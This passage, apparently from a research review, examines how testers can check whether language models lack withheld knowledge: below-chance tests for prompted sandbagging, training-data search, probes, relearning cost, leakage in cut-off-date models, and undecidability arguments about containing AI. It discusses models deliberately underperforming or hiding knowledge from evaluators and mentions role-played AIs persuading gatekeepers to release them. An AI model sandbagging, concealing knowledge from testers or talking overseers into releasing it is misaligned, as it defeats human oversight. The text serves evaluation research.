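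*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, so their scores did not fall below chance in the way the test requires. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options to study this preference. An unusual spread of answers could itself be a warning sign, though probably not a reliable one with a sufficiently sophisticated model, according to the follow-up. A score well below chance is still good evidence that a model knows the subject, but a model that scores at chance may know it too.

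The risk that a model will hide restricted knowledge depends on why the designers withheld it. If they removed virology to keep it from users, the model may have no reason to hide what it knows, though somebody could deliberately train it to. The risk is greater if they withheld information about the testers, because a model that has that information may also have a reason to hide it. This restriction is also awkward to check, because a developer who has filtered out text about AI evaluations, as Rathi and Radford suggest, can find out whether the model recognises a test only by giving it one.

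### Training data, internal activity and relearning

Outside checks don't depend on the model's cooperation. The most direct is to search its training text. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for the model OLMo-2, whose training text is searchable, using statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. They counted exact matches and found that the committee's text in the training data ended on 2 November 2022, a year before the developers' stated cut-off.

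An exact search of the training text can prove that a restricted document got in, but not that the information stayed out, because it misses paraphrases and translations. It also can't show what the model learned from the documents it was trained on, or what it inferred from several of them through out-of-context reasoning. The search requires access to the training text, which few leading developers give to outsiders.

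Without that access, auditors can try to infer from the model's predictions whether it has seen a document. One method, called Min-K%, looks at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. If *E* is the 20% of tokens to which it gave the lowest probabilities, the document's score is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*. The idea is that an unfamiliar document will contain some very surprising tokens, which lower its score, while a document from the training text will contain fewer. But a model may find a document easy to predict just because it resembles others. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the scores sorted documents by era and type. Among documents of the same type and year, the scores did not separate those that were in OLMo-2's training text from those that weren't.

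Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Suppose they have withheld the capitals of countries. They record the model's activity as it processes the names of many cities, train the probe to pick out the capitals among half of them, and test it on the other half. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information that helps to identify capitals, even if the model never names one. But capitals tend to be large, so the probe may have detected only information about city size. If the probe fails, the model may lack the information or may store it in a form that the probe can't read. Researchers also need the right answers to train the probe, so they can look only for knowledge they already have.

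O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to their models' internal activity that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the real test. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, but it failed when the models could not compare the options. The researchers suspect that the changes made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. If they had used only the multiple-choice test, they might have concluded that the filter had left the biology knowledge in place.

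Relearning cost, the amount of further training a model needs to acquire withheld knowledge, avoids some of these problems. A model that has merely stopped showing its knowledge should recover it quickly, whereas one that never had it must learn it. To make the comparison, testers need a reference model that never learned the subject. If the suspect model needs *T* tokens of training to reach a certain score and the reference model needs *T*<sub>0</sub>, they can calculate

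$$r = \frac{T}{T_0}.$$

A ratio near 1 suggests that the suspect model had no head start, and a ratio near 0 suggests that it already had most of the knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the unlearned model's ratio was 50/350, or one-seventh, when measured against the filtered model.

A low ratio can have an innocent explanation, since Marosi and Antal's model quickly learned capitals that it could not yet produce reliably. Quick relearning therefore shows that the model can easily acquire the knowledge, which may be all that a developer worried about attackers needs to know. Slow relearning shows only that the model learned slowly from that text with that training method. It might learn faster from better text or with a better method. O'Brien and colleagues say that fine-tuning attacks are difficult to compare across studies.

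Testers who measure relearning also have to teach a copy of the model what they wanted to withhold, and then delete that copy. Training on unrelated text avoids this. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia, the restricted biology came back in models that relied only on circuit breaking, but not in the filtered models. The circuit-breaking models must therefore have had the knowledge already. This is a useful early check, although a model that passes could still contain knowledge that unrelated training doesn't bring out.

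### Omissions from the list and the test

Nearly all these checks start from someone's idea of which knowledge the model should lack. If the designers forgot a subject when they built the filter, the testers will probably forget it too, especially if they use the same list. The model will then pass every test even though it contains knowledge of the forgotten subject.

Luo and colleagues' test shows how such a gap can arise. They started with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and removed those whose descriptions revealed a year. They had a modern language model answer questions about the remaining 2,148 and kept the 1,744 it got right. The researchers acknowledge that this favours events the modern model knows. If an old-text model had learned an obscure fact from a stray modern footnote, the test would be unlikely to include a question about it.

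Two teams working separately can estimate how much they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 60 items of dangerous knowledge and the other lists 50, and 30 items appear on both lists. The second team found 30 of the first team's 60 items, or half. If it also found half of everything there was to find, its 50 items are half of the total, so

$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

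Together the teams listed 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different items, which leaves an estimated 20 on neither list. The estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 84 to 115 items in total, or 4 to 35 missing.

The main assumption is that an item's presence on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. This won't hold for teams that have read the same textbooks. Suppose there are another 40 items that neither team would think of, perhaps because nobody on either team has worked in the relevant field. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 140, with 60 items missing from both lists instead of 20. Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. Choosing teams with different backgrounds helps, but if they divide the subject between them, the overlap will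 be too small and the estimate too high.

The estimate also counts every item equally, even though one of the missing 20 could matter more than the 80 on the lists. It doesn't cover dangerous combinations of harmless items unless the teams list those too. Still, it gives designers a reason to keep looking. If two teams of similar experts have only 30 items in common, the combined list is clearly unfinished.

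### Models with a cut-off date

Models trained only on text from before a certain date are the best available test of these methods, because the date defines exactly what knowledge is restricted. If a model with a 1913 cut-off can describe the Second World War, later information has leaked into its training.

Several of the leaks came from mistaken dates. Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, gave answers about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both answers to journals and other serials in their largest collection of books. The catalogue may date a serial by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass a filter for text from before 1914. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, date filters on search tools have a similar weakness because web pages often carry unreliable dates.

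The developers of talkie used a classifier to look for anachronistic words and phrases in each document, but it missed enough that the 13-billion-parameter model could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *Introducing talkie* also describes a leak that no check on the original books would find. The developers need software to turn scanned pages into text, and the more accurate modern systems sometimes insert modern facts that were never on the page. Later training can also change a model's style. After the developers used a modern model to judge a smaller version of talkie's answers during training, it produced lists like those on present-day websites.

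To check whether the cut-offs had held, Luo and colleagues measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised each model. They calculated

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{description and year})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

for each event and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose around the cut-off dates of the old-text models but stayed roughly flat for a modern one. This is good evidence that the cut-offs had largely worked. It can't rule out leaks, because a few familiar events hardly change the average for a decade in which most events are unfamiliar.

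Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models from five projects about individual events. The table shows the share of events for which each model gave correct information that was not in the description, whether or not it got the year right. For projects with several versions of a model, the table shows the version with the most leakage.

| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
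|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed the least sign of leakage, but its score of zero on 1,350 questions about events after its cut-off is weak evidence that nothing leaked. It could recall only 0.5% of what it was asked about earlier events. At that rate, it would have answered only about seven of the later questions correctly even if it had read as much about later events as about earlier ones.

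Dividing the last column by the one before it roughly adjusts for this, giving 1.7% for talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM. TypewriterLM may therefore have absorbed more forbidden knowledge than talkie, despite its lower leakage rate. These figures rest on only about nine and seven leaked answers, respectively, and some of those could be lucky guesses, so the order could easily be wrong. But they show why testers should report how well a model recalls permitted facts as well as forbidden ones.

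A statistical test can also miss a leak when the models are small. Arunkumar and colleagues examined models that were nearly identical except for their cut-off dates, and compared each model's scores on outcomes from before and after its cut-off. Across five of them, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The test could not detect knowledge even of outcomes that the models might well have read about, so it would have been unlikely to detect a minor leak.

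Luo and colleagues say their tests would miss leaks of social values from after 1913. A value has no date and no single right answer, so testers would have to draw out particular responses and judge whether they sounded too modern. A cut-off date settles which facts a model may know, but does little to help testers check its attitudes.

### Whether a general check is possible

Some researchers argue that the difficulty of checking an AI system is partly a matter of mathematics. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) started from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. The paper's argument shows that a perfect detector of harmful programs would be such a procedure:

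1. Suppose that someone has written a program, Harm, that takes any program *R* and input *D*, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. *T* can't harm anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm if *T* stops, and none if *T* runs forever.
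4. Give HaltHarm to Harm for inspection, without running it. Harm's report also reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent system could run any program that a computer can run. Under that assumption, no procedure could decide for every such system and every state of the world whether the system would do harm, so no procedure could contain all the harmful systems and no others.

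The same argument applies to secrets. If HaltHarm prints a withheld fact instead of harming people, the proof shows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever reveal the fact.

But a result about all possible programs doesn't rule out checking a particular one. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print the number 4 will stop and reveal no secrets. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes the same point about Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't settle whether someone can find the answer for a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this too, and note that researchers can use approximate checks with a small rate of error and can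 prove properties of restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains.

The comparison Alfonseca and colleagues draw with busy beavers shows that particular cases can be solved even when the general problem cannot. A busy beaver is the program of a given size, on a very simple kind of computer, that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had not settled the five-state case because nobody could prove whether about 40 candidates ever stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it by working through the remaining programs.

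For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, the obstacle is size. The model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a limited answer always comes to an end. In principle, testers could try every possible prompt and see whether the withheld fact ever appeared. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, however, there are

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

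prompts to try. Many would contain the fact themselves, so the testers would also have to separate repetition from knowledge. If the model can keep unlimited notes and run programs for as long as it likes, the calculation no longer has a fixed end, and the undecidability argument becomes relevant again.

Fox also disputes how much the 2021 paper proved about containment. He agrees the result follows if "contained" describes only a machine's outputs, but he thinks a contained machine must also avoid leaking secrets while it works. Two machines could give identical answers even though one of them briefly wrote a secret in its memory, where an observer might read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover differences in how machines reach the same output, so it doesn't settle whether a general check is possible under Fox's definition. He still suspects it isn't, partly because people playing the role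 of a confined AI have talked their gatekeepers into releasing them. Those experiments show that people are a weak part of a barrier, but they provide little evidence about what a procedure can decide.

Designers can make checking easier by building a simpler system. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but he allows that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could be restricted in this way, because a system meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change has to take in far more information about the world than a train scheduler does.
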